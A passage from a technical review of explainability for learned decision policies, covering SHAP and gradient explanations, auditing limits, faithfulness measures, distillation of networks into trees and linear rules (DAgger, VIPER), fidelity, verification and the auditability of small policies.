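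SHAP compares a case with a reference set. It wasn't designed to predict the effect of a change, but people do use it that way. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trial eligibility rules that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival results.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that gradients, unlike SHAP, reveal whether the output is sensitive to a feature, as long as the change is small enough. This doesn't contradict the finding that gradients are uninformative, because how small the change must be depends on the policy. For the rippled score, it must be well under €200. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the policy many times on altered inputs, which requires access to the policy.

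### Adding a proven limit

A recipient who can't run the policy needs something to go with the explanation. For gradients, Günther and colleagues derive what is needed. If the slope changes by at most β for each unit of distance, a forecast based on the slope at x₀ is wrong by at most

error ≤ (β/2) · distance²

Suppose that at a patient's current blood pressure, a dosing policy raises the dose by 0.2 units per point, and that this slope changes by at most β = 0.01 for each point. For a reading five points higher, the slope predicts an increase of 1 unit with an error of at most 0.125, so a doctor can rely on the prediction. For a reading 40 points higher, the slope predicts an increase of 8 units, but the error could also be 8, so the dose might not rise at all.

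The same formula explains why the rippled score fails. Its β is 10,000, so at an income of €20,106, where the slope is 11, the formula guarantees a higher score only for income rises of less than €220.

The limit doesn't have to hold for the whole policy. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is informative if it comes with a distance and a guarantee of how little the gradient changes within that distance. They also prove it for policies that consist of linear pieces, provided the recipient knows where the pieces begin and end. The two-unit thermostat is such a policy. At 20.5 °C, with 10 °C outside and one person in the room, all its slopes were zero, which revealed very little. But the slopes stay at zero as long as

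T + 0.1·O ≥ 21 and N ≤ 0.5·T − 8

With these two conditions added, the reviewer knows the heating is off in every state that meets them. Most working networks also consist of linear pieces, but each unit can add a condition, so describing one piece may take hundreds of conditions, and that piece may cover very few states.

Somebody has to prove the limit, because measurements can miss the ripples. An analyst who checked the slope of the rippled score every €628 could find 11 at every point and conclude that the policy was a steep straight line. The recipient also has to trust the proof, which is hard if it comes from the party whose decision is in dispute.

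Günther and colleagues offer their results as support for a broader conjecture, that a policy allows useful local explanations of all its actions only if it is already simple. Even if the conjecture is true, people could still need post-hoc explanations, because "simple" here means only that the policy doesn't vary much. A network with thousands of weights could have a very low β and still be impossible for a person to work through. Post-hoc explanations would be useful there if the bank or manufacturer could prove the limit.

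### Same predictions, different explanations

Bordt and colleagues had earlier measured how much explanations vary on ordinary datasets. They trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict from 12 features whether a person earns more than $50,000, and it was right 87% of the time. They then explained its prediction for one person with LIME, two versions of SHAP, and a counterfactual method. The four explanations differed markedly. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, while the counterfactual method ranked capital gains highest. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since the methods measure different things, and Bordt and colleagues say this is their point.

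Counterfactuals were even more plentiful, with more than 100 different ones for each person in a German dataset of credit applicants with 20 features. They also depend on the choice of model. Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant from one model and tried them on a second model that had made the same decision and was about equally accurate. Fewer than half of them changed the second model's decision.

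In another test, they trained a linear model and a random forest, which combines the outputs of many trees, to predict how diabetes would progress. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but the SHAP values differed for a patient on whom the models agreed. As with the two alarm policies, this may reflect a real difference in the models' predictions for cases unlike those in the data, rather than an error.

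Very different models can also produce similar explanations. Bordt and colleagues trained one model to recognise breast cancer and another of the same kind on randomly shuffled diagnoses. The first was 96% accurate and the second 36%, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. This is the more alarming result for a reviewer, who could not have told from a plausible chart that the second model had learned nothing. The published charts cover only a handful of people per dataset, so they show that such cases occur but not how often.

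Whoever picks the model and the method can shape the explanations that a reviewer sees.

### Checking explanations from the outside

Applicants could try to protect themselves by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive and looking for inconsistencies. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many cases they would need.

A local explanation can be treated as a simple rule plus a region in which the rule is supposed to match the policy. An anchor has this form explicitly, and a gradient has it implicitly because it amounts to a linear rule for nearby states. An explanation is bad if its rule disagrees with the policy too often within its region. The auditor wants to estimate the share of explanations that are bad, but has only a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations.

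To check an explanation, the auditor needs other cases that fall inside its region. If the region covers one applicant in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population that the smallest region covers. With fewer cases, every auditing method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some policy and set of explanations. They also describe a method that needs a number of cases growing at about the same rate, so auditing is possible when the regions are large.

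An explanation's region can shrink very quickly as features are added. In their example, the cases lie on three nested spheres, and the policy makes one decision on the middle sphere and the other decision on the inner and outer ones. Any linear explanation of a case on the outer sphere, with a ball around the case as its region, is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in that region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With six features, as in the thermostat, that limit is one case in 243. With the 20 features of the German credit data, it would be about one in 1.2 billion.

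Real applicants don't lie on nested spheres, and their features usually overlap enough that the data is less spread out than it would be with 20 independent features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that regions are also tiny for image explanation methods, but they infer this from how the explanations look and don't measure it. They expect anchors to be both useful and auditable for data with few features.

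SHAP doesn't fit their framework because it comes with neither a region nor a rule. That doesn't make it easier to audit, because someone who receives only SHAP values for a decision has no stated claim about neighbouring cases to test.

Passing such an audit would also show only that the rules match the policy locally, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that matching explanations can still mislead in other ways. They conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that the explanations are sound, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. An auditor who can run the policy doesn't have to wait for a second applicant in the region. But as Bordt and colleagues observed, this auditor could also test the policy directly.

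### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

Developers often answer such doubts with a faithfulness score, meant to measure how accurately an explanation reflects the policy's behaviour. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency tests whether the features an explanation names would produce the output on their own. Comprehensiveness tests whether removing those features changes the output. Infidelity tests how well an attribution predicts changes in the output when the input changes.

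Suppose a bank's risk score adds 0.5 for a missed payment and 0.4 for high debt. It adds another 0.4 if high debt comes with a short job history, and the total is capped at 1. An applicant with all three problems scores 1. One explanation names the missed payment and another names the high debt.

| Measure | Missed payment | High debt | More faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: score with only the named problem | 0.5 | 0.4 | Missed payment |
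| Comprehensiveness: score without the named problem | 0.8 | 0.5 | High debt |

Neither measurement is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "accurately reflects the policy" is an incomplete requirement, and that whoever evaluates explanations has to specify the rest and justify that choice by the setting in which people will use the explanations. They apply this to a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons in its refusal letters. The setting justified some of the choices built into the procedure but not others.

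In the example, the bank's threshold can help to decide between the two explanations. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a score of 0.6 or more. Removing the missed payment leaves the applicant at 0.8, so the bank still refuses her. Paying off the debt lowers her score to 0.5, so the bank approves the loan. An applicant who wants to know what to fix therefore needs the explanation that does better on comprehensiveness, which is the debt. A bank that considered only sufficiency would have told her about the missed payment instead.

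## Is a tree or linear copy of a neural policy an explanation or a replacement?

In distillation, a developer trains a simpler policy to imitate a neural network, then reads that policy instead of explaining the network's actions one at a time. Kohler and colleagues produced the linear policy for the underpowered car this way, fitting its nine numbers to a network's choices. A copy's value to a reviewer depends mainly on whether the copy or the network then makes the decisions.

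Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, made a copy that they intended to deploy. They trained neural networks to choose the gears of a simulated car from its speed, its engine speed and the position of the accelerator pedal. The safety standard for car software, ISO 26262, does not account for machine learning, so engineers still control gearboxes with look-up tables. Laflamme and colleagues therefore fitted a tree with three levels of tests to one network's choices and wrote the tree out as a table. It uses two thresholds for road speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries. This is the half for a pedal pressed no more than halfway, with identical rows merged and road speeds rounded:

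| Engine speed (rpm) | Up to 20 km/h | 20 to 40 km/h | Above 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,091 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 2,091 to 3,667 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Above 3,667 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The 5 at the bottom right looks odd. During a simulated drive, the tree shifted down to fifth gear at high speed while the network stayed in eighth. Laflamme and colleagues attribute this to the tree being so shallow.

If the manufacturer installs the table, this entry directly explains the gear change. The car changed down because it was travelling faster than 40 km/h with the engine above 3,667 rpm. An engineer who dislikes the entry can replace it with an 8 and repeat the tests. But if the network controls the gearbox and the manufacturer only shows the table to a certifier, the same entry is a false statement about the car, and editing it does not change how the car behaves. The table is then a surrogate, and the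 reasons it gives can be correct only where it agrees with the network.

On the standard test drive, the network achieved 46.50 miles per gallon, the tree 40.88 and the existing control logic 38.76, so the tree kept about a quarter of the network's improvement over that logic. The tree followed the required speed better, with no faults, while the other two had eight each. Laflamme and colleagues picked this tree because it was the smallest that beat the existing logic on that drive. Three-level trees generally did worse on other drives, and nobody had yet tried one in a real car. The tree also changes gear much more often than the existing logic, because the reward did not include comfort. An engineer could read all 30 entries without noticing this, since it only shows up when the car is moving.

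### From plain imitation to VIPER

Laflamme and colleagues had only three features, so they could query the network on a grid of 100 values per feature, a million states in total. Larger problems have too many states for a grid, so the developer has to collect states by running a policy. In plain imitation, the developer runs the network, records each state with the network's action, and fits a tree to the records.

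The weakness of this method is that the records contain only states the network reaches. Once the tree makes a mistake, it may enter a state unlike any in the records, where it is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst case of T²·ε expected mistakes over T steps, where ε is the error rate on the states the expert visits. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and an episode of 200 steps, the worst case is 40 expected mistakes. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the expected number would be 0.2.

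Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the states that the copy itself reaches:

1. Run the network, record its states and actions, and fit a first copy.
2. Run the copy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the network what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier records and fit a new copy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the copy that does best in a separate test.

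The copy therefore learns how the network would recover from the copy's own mistakes. If recovery takes only a few steps, the expected loss from those mistakes grows in proportion to the episode length T instead of T². If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for plain imitation. DAgger also requires querying the network at will, so an outsider with only a log of past decisions can't use it.

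DAgger treats every disagreement as equally bad. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) shows how badly this can go wrong, using an example that is essentially a corridor, which we can make ten steps long. The network moves left and turns off just before the end to collect a prize of 30. A prize of 29.5 lies at the right-hand end.

| Copy | Steps on which it agrees with the network | Reward |
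|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Always go right | 1 of 10 | 29.5 |

The copy that always goes left gets no reward because it misses the one turn that mattered. A developer who chose between the two copies by how often they matched the neural policy's actions would still pick this one.

Their method, VIPER, follows the same loop as DAgger but gives each state a weight before fitting the tree:

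weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's expected total reward from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the network takes action a first and then follows its usual policy, and the minimum is over all actions. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action in that state. Suppose V is 20 in two states of a ball game. When the ball is far away, the worst move still leaves 19.9, so the weight is 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst move leaves 19, so the weight is 1. VIPER then draws the second state ten times as often when it builds the training set, which concentrates the tree's limited number of tests on states where a mistake loses more reward.

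In the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that won every point, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same result. *MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER to several agents at once, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires.

The Pong network received images of the screen, whereas the tree received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. The tree's tests therefore can't be the steps by which the network chose its moves, however often the two agree. The different inputs make the tree far easier to read, and they are harmless if the tree plays the game in the network's place. But if the tree is meant to explain the network, somebody has to show that the network's moves depend on those seven quantities in the same way the tree's moves do.

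### What a fidelity score leaves out

Fidelity is the share of tested states in which the copy chooses the same action as the network:

fidelity = (number of states where the actions match) / (number of states tested)

Even a copy with 98% fidelity can still disagree with the policy several times in a long episode. Over 200 steps, it disagrees four times on average. If disagreements are independent, its chance of matching the policy at every step is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%, and raising that chance to 50% would require a fidelity of about 99.65%.

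Disagreements are rarely independent, though. If they came in runs of 20, the same 98% agreement would mean one run every five episodes on average. Roughly 82% of episodes would then contain no disagreements, while the rest would contain many more than if disagreements were independent. A reviewer therefore needs to know where the disagreements occur as well as how many there are, especially because complaints and accidents tend to involve unusual states.

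The choice of test states matters too. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a network that balanced a pole on a moving cart with the tree meant to replace it. On recorded states, the tree's forces closely matched the network's. When the tree controlled the cart, it kept rapidly reversing the force, while the network pushed smoothly.

High fidelity can also be trivial. Qian and colleagues distilled their Ms. Pac-Man agent, which always took the same action, into a tree with a single leaf that matched the agent perfectly but explained almost nothing. A fidelity score should therefore be compared with that of a copy that always takes the most common action.

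Some disagreements between a copy and the original policy don't matter. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) built a pendulum task with 100 numbered actions, in which different actions can produce nearly the same force. A copy that picks a different action from the original counts as wrong even when the pendulum moves in nearly the same way.

For these reasons, fidelity is a poor guide to performance. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, Qian and colleagues' tree agreed with one network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. A copy based on logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the network's return. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in Atari games, where one copy performed poorly at 82.9% fidelity and another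 performed well at 54.7%.

Qian and colleagues respond by treating return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. That is sensible for a replacement, but a surrogate meant to explain the network should be judged first on fidelity. A copy that achieves twice the network's return must be behaving differently, so a reader who takes its rules for the network's will be misled.

They cut the printed trees to three levels to fit the page, but measured fidelity and return on the full trees. The diagram therefore shows a third policy, for which they report neither figure. They also asked 50 people to work out actions from a Ms. Pac-Man tree and rate their trust in it. This measures whether people can follow the tree, but not whether they understood the network. The listed questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, while the printed tree starts by testing feature 13, so the participants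 may not have seen that tree.

### One action, two reasons

Even if a reviewer confirms that the network and the surrogate chose the same action in a particular case, the surrogate's reason may be wrong. In the gear table, a car at 60 km/h with its engine at 3,600 rpm and a lightly pressed pedal gets eighth gear, and the table implies that it would have got fifth at 3,700 rpm. Judging by the test drive, the network probably chooses eighth in both states, so the table is probably wrong about what would have changed the network's choice.

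The two-alarm example shows that even perfect fidelity isn't enough. A tree that tests only alarm 1 matches the original shutdown policy as long as the alarms go on and off together. If alarm 2 fails, the tree would shut the machine down and the original would let it run.

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) demonstrates this with trained policies. It used a model checker, a program that examines every reachable state of a system, to confirm that several policies behaved identically. But their feature attributions differed, and so did their behavior once conditions changed. A developer who tests a surrogate only under normal conditions can't tell which of several such policies it resembles.

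A surrogate can sometimes distinguish between two reasons for the same action by drawing on behaviour in other states. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated rescue team in which an engineer robot clears rubble. When the robot moves east, its strategy might be to explore every room first or to clear rubble as soon as it finds any. Zhang and colleagues fit a tree to the robot's behaviour and give the path that leads to the action to a language model, which turns it into a plain-language explanation. If the path tests only for unexplored rooms, the language model can infer that the robot is exploring.

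The test used robots that followed hand-written rules, so the true strategy was known. In ambiguous states with an exploring robot, the language model identified the strategy in 18 of 20 cases when it was given the tree path, and in none when it was given examples of the robot's states and actions instead. This is good evidence that a tree can extract useful information from behaviour. However, the model identified the robot's specific goal in only 7 of the 20 cases, and hand-written rules are much easier to express as a tree than a neural network is. The explanation also depends on two approximations, the tree's and the language model's, and readers can't tell from fluent text where either went wrong.

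For one disputed decision, a reviewer can test the surrogate's reason more directly. The path through the tree defines a box of states, such as all speeds above 40 km/h with the engine between 2,091 and 3,667 rpm and the pedal no more than halfway down. The reviewer can treat the tree's rule for that box as a hypothesis and test it on the network. Running the network on many realistic states inside the box shows how often the rule holds there, and running it on states just outside shows whether the network's decision changes at the boundaries.

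### Does a proof about the tree apply to the network?

Trees are much easier to verify than networks, so some developers prove a property of the tree and then argue that the network it copies has that property too. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, did this for simulated drones that exchange messages while looking for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. In the main experiment, with five drones, they copied each drone's network into a tree with 15 levels and about 1,800 internal nodes. The trees reached 97.9% fidelity with 50 features that Farooq and Iqbal had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target, but only 78.2% with the drones' raw observations.

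They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in systems with random steps. The model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five for safety. The calculated chance of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

To carry this result over to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound:

risk under the network ≤ risk under the tree + H · ε

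where H is the number of steps and ε is the share of states in which the two disagree. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the bound is 0.003 + 4.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, this guarantees nothing, as they acknowledge. For the bound to keep the collision risk below 1%, ε would have to be at most 0.0035%, or about one disagreement in 28,600 decisions. Their test set of 20,000 states is too small to establish such a low rate.

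They therefore ran the networks themselves for 10,000 simulated episodes:

| Event | Calculated from the tree | Measured on the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the permitted area | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Capturing all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

Farooq and Iqbal offer a plausible reason for the close safety figures: only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells, where a wrong move could cause a collision. In all six comparisons they report, the tree also looked slightly worse than the networks, so the errors were on the cautious side. The method does not ensure that this will happen again.

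However, the evidence about the networks comes from the simulation. Anyone who has run 10,000 episodes can estimate the collision rate without the tree. The calculation isn't quite a proof about the tree either, because the PRISM model adds random actions to represent the tree's uncertainty and estimates the behaviour of neighbouring drones from recorded episodes. Farooq and Iqbal say they don't claim guaranteed upper limits. For people who want to read the policy, they suggest extracting the 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions, which seems a more practical use of a tree this size.

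Bastani and colleagues' work on a simplified version of Pong shows how much more useful a proof about a copy is when the copy makes the decisions. VIPER produced a 31-node tree, and both the tree and the network played perfectly in test games. An automated theorem prover then found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree could move the paddle back and forth and miss. The network didn't make this mistake. Bastani and colleagues fixed the tree by adding one test at the top, and the prover confirmed that the repaired tree never loses under the game's rules.

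The proof gives a developer who deploys the repaired tree a guarantee that no number of test games could provide, but a developer who keeps the network learns almost nothing about it from the proof. The error was only in the copy, and Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the network had errors of its own.

### Pruned trees

Many distilled trees are too large to read, so developers look for ways to shrink them. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, started with trees of up to 1,024 end points. Before pruning, most of these had returns close to those of their networks, but a few had far lower or far higher returns. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree's return was 5,023 and the network's was 8,898. On LunarLander, the tree did better, with 233 against 149. Replacing the network with the tree would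 therefore reduce the return on HalfCheetah and increase it on LunarLander, but in both cases the gap is a reason for caution about using the tree to explain its network.

A larger tree can narrow the gap. In an earlier HalfCheetah experiment with a different network, Bastani and colleagues' tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. Sometimes a small tree can't represent what the network does. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that copies then perform poorly, so a developer who wants to deploy a tree has reason to train one directly.

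Ringer and Tokic's main pruning method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited ones and runs the tree again. It keeps the change only if the reward stays above a set minimum. On a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, the full tree's average return was 236.5. The return fell to 137.9 when the tree was pruned to 116 leaves, then rose to 206.4 at 32 leaves, 78% of the network's return. Results varied widely between episodes, so some of this drop and recovery is probably noise. A person can read a tree with 32 leaves in full.

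The method never checks whether the pruned tree still agrees with the network, so each accepted cut can take the tree further from the network as long as the reward holds up. This is fine for a replacement but bad for a surrogate. Removing rarely visited nodes is risky even for a replacement. A node that handles an engine failure may be visited once in 10,000 episodes, and the reward test won't detect its removal if no test episode includes a failure. Ringer and Tokic do record each cut with its measured effect, so a reviewer can see what they removed and test those situations separately.

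### A trading rule from a linear copy

Dispoto and colleagues distilled a trading policy into a linear one. The original policy was a set of boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. It was not a neural network, but it was just as hard to read as a whole. At each step it could buy one unit of an asset, sell one short or do nothing. Its input features described the time, recent prices and the order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell at each price.

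Like VIPER, their method prioritises decisions with large consequences, but it works from a fixed set of recorded episodes. It adjusts the linear policy's weights to favour actions with high expected returns under the original policy, and penalises differences between the two policies' action probabilities. The result was close to a one-line rule: buy if buyers are offering more volume at the best price than sellers, and sell if they are offering less. This makes economic sense because strong demand tends to push the price up. The linear copy made a reasonable profit in a simulation without transaction costs.

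Dispoto and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned this rule, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that a policy using the rule earns much of the same profit. They found that most of the original policy's features had high importance, and they compare the two policies by profit without reporting a fidelity figure. The original might use the imbalance between buyers and sellers in ordinary conditions and something else when prices move sharply. A linear copy would average over such differences because it applies one set of weights to every state.

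A bank that traded with the linear policy could give its validator the rule as an exact account of each trade. If the bank kept the boosted trees, the validator would have to test the rule on them, for instance by swapping the buyers' and sellers' volumes with everything else unchanged and counting how often the trade reverses. *ORCAID* (2026) similarly uses rule-based copies to look for weaknesses in the original policy. It takes a change to the original's behaviour from the copy, and if the changed policy earns a higher return, the original had a weakness there.

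## Are linear and tree policies easier to audit, and what do they cost in performance?

When a linear or tree policy makes the decisions itself, reviewers can read the actual rule. Whether a developer should use one depends on how much easier it is to audit than a neural network and how much worse it performs. Kohler and colleagues measured both for about 40,000 policies, without using human readers.

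### Forty thousand small policies

They started with published neural networks for 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. They distilled these networks into linear policies, trees and oblique trees of five sizes each, and new neural networks of four sizes. An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of features at each step instead of a single feature. All the copies, including the new networks, were tiny by current standards.

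Their two measures of simulatability are the time a computer needs to compute one action and the policy's size in bytes, both taken after rewriting every policy as plain step-by-step code. Without the rewriting, policies of the same class got nearly the same scores whatever their size, because library routines hid the computation. Trees take less time than networks because each action uses only one path through the tree, but a network can be smaller in bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

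A computer's effort is only a rough guide to a person's. A processor multiplies 30.83 by 0.02 about as quickly as it checks whether 0.02 is below 0.05, but the multiplication takes a person longer, so the timings probably understate the advantage of trees. Size in bytes doesn't reflect whether the features mean anything. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* gives a short linear formula for an Atari agent, with eight terms such as −0.0083·x₅, but the features have no names. Kohler and colleagues defend their measures by noting that the results agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. Ringer and Tokic, who built on this benchmark, also used measures like these in place of user studies, and say that controlled user studies are still necessary.

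Slack, Friedler and colleagues provide some direct support for the time measure in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019). They asked 1,000 people to work out a model's answer by hand, then to judge how it would change for a slightly different input without redoing the calculation. The models were trees, logistic regressions and neural networks with three hidden units, all trained on artificial data with two to five features. In one tree, an input that reached its answer at the fifth level took 17 operations, and one that went down to the tenth took 32. As the number of operations rose, participants took longer and made more mistakes. They did better with trees and logistic regressions than with networks, and the largest networks were too hard for them. The study didn't test whether anyone could understand a whole policy.

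### Where small policies succeed

On the classic control problems, the copies in Kohler and colleagues' benchmark almost always performed as well as the original networks. On the robot tasks and Atari games they performed worse on average, though some did well. No class of policy was best on every task.

| Task | Features | Reward that counts as solving it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 200 | A small network gives the best balance of reward and readability |
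| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 17 | 3,000 | Some fairly readable policies solve it |
| Pong | 20 | 14 | A tree gives the best balance, and the least readable copies fail |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,000 | No copy of any class solves it |

The number of features was the best predictor of how readable a good policy for a task could be. The small networks also failed on Seaquest, so the game seems to have been too hard for small copies of any kind. This weakens the result as evidence against linear and tree policies in particular. Only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games, so there is the least evidence about the hardest tasks.

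Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise in Pong. But the copies imitated a large network's moves, so networks can play the game. The small networks' failures may have more to do with how well they learned to imitate the large one.

A policy can also "solve" a task without performing as well as a network. The threshold for solving HalfCheetah is 3,000, while the network in Ringer and Tokic's experiments scored 8,898. A reviewer who hears that a readable policy "solves" a task should therefore ask what the best network scores.

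### Questions that software can answer

Reviewers can also use software to examine a policy, so they may still be able to audit one that is too large to read. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares classes of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer certain questions about a decision. The paper assumes that every feature and decision is binary.

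For example, suppose a bank adds up points for an applicant's problems and refuses anyone with six or more:

```
missed payment 5, high debt 4, short job history 2, no savings 1
```

An applicant with the first three problems has 11 points, so the bank refuses her. She or a reviewer might ask four questions:

- How few entries would have to change for the bank to approve her? Removing the missed payment leaves six points, which is still a refusal. Removing the debt as well leaves two, so the answer is two entries.
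- Do the missed payment and the debt settle the matter? They add up to nine points, so the bank would refuse her whatever the other entries were.
- What is the smallest set of entries that settles it? No single entry reaches six points, so the smallest set has two.
- How many of the possible applicants with a missed payment does the bank refuse? It refuses all those with at least one other problem, which is seven of the eight combinations.

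With four features, anyone can answer these questions for any policy. Barceló and colleagues worked out what happens as policies grow:

| Question | Linear policy | Decision diagram | Neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Whether given entries settle the decision | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Smallest set of entries that settles it | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
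| Number of possible cases with a given decision | Hard (#P-complete) | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) |

A question about a policy is "easy" if the time needed to compute the answer grows no faster than some fixed power of the policy's size. It is "hard" if no method can answer it that fast for every policy, assuming standard but unproved conjectures such as P ≠ NP hold. It is "harder still" if it would probably stay hard even for a computer that could answer NP questions instantly. A decision diagram here is a tree whose branches may rejoin and which never tests the same feature twice on one path. Ordinary trees with yes-or-no features are a special case.

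Linear policies do better than trees on the smallest set because each entry contributes the same number of points whatever the other entries are. The software can rank the entries by points and add them up from the top until they settle the decision. In a tree, the importance of an entry depends on the branch:

```
if employed:      refuse if missed payment, otherwise approve
if not employed:  refuse if missed payment or high debt, otherwise approve
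```

For an employed applicant with a missed payment, the path through the tree tests both employment and payments. But the missed payment alone is enough for refusal, because the tree refuses anyone who has one, employed or not. To detect this, the software has to examine a branch the applicant never reached, and a large tree may have too many combinations of branches to examine. A refusal letter that quoted the path would be true, but it would mention employment, which made no difference. This problem, which linear policies avoid, is a good reason for a bank not to copy tree paths straight into its letters.

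Trees have a smaller advantage in counting than the table suggests. For a tree, software can count cases by working up from the end points. For a linear policy, this is equivalent to counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit, which is hard in general. But Barceló and colleagues show that it is easy if the weights are small whole numbers, like the bank's points, and that a good approximation is easy to compute for any weights. Neither shortcut works for networks in general. Under a further assumption, they prove that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

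These results describe the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to check. Kohler and colleagues measured how long checks take in practice on their small networks. For each task, they generated 500 random questions about whether any state within certain limits leads to an action within certain limits. For a spacecraft, one question might be whether the policy ever pushes the craft downwards when it is close to the ground. The time needed to rule out any such state rose exponentially with the size of the network. They didn't time trees because trees need different software, which would have made the comparison unfair.

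Linear and tree policies can lose their auditing advantage when a reviewer cares only about realistic cases. A counterfactual about a 19-year-old with 20 years of employment is useless, so the software must exclude such applicants. *Hard to Explain* (2024) shows that if a neural network judges which cases are realistic, questions about a linear model or decision diagram become largely as hard as questions about a network. A developer who wants to keep the advantage therefore needs a simple description of the realistic states, such as a list of limits. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds the same ranking of model classes for another kind of question, such as how much of an applicant's file could change while the bank still refused her.

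### Do readers find more faults?

The results so far concern how much effort it takes to check a policy. They don't show that people who can read a policy will notice its flaws. The best example of someone noticing a flaw by reading a policy comes from Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents in which software lists the objects on the screen and calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and a distilled tree then chooses the move. They traced the tree's path for one move in Pong and found that the choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a short delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's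 paddle are more than 99% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of both the tree agent and ordinary neural agents that learned from images fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps for the neural agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible way to play. The researchers fixed the tree agent by removing the opponent from its inputs and retraining it. It could then play whether or not the opponent was visible.

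The tree directly showed the fault in its own agent, but for the image-based networks it provided only a hypothesis, which the experiment supported. However, a screen with a missing paddle is unfamiliar and might impair a network's play for other reasons. Delfosse and colleagues also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. That seems a fairer test, and they count its results as further evidence against the saliency maps.

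Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, found a similar fault in an agent that crosses a small grid containing lava. The goal was always in the top right corner. Their tree had learned to follow the wall and avoid the lava, but nothing about reaching the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it on random layouts, the new tree included tests for the goal. The grid's designers built it to expose this kind of mistake, so the researchers knew what to look for. Moving the goal would have exposed the same mistake in a network, but the tree made it obvious which test to run.

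In both cases, specialists read a tree with named features, looking for general faults. The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues instead asked members of the public to judge one estimate at a time. Seeing the weights tended to make people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, unless a note warned them that the apartment was unusual. Seeing the weights didn't help with ordinary apartments either. People followed a transparent two-feature model no more closely than an opaque eight-feature one, although on average they would have done better by copying the model's estimates.

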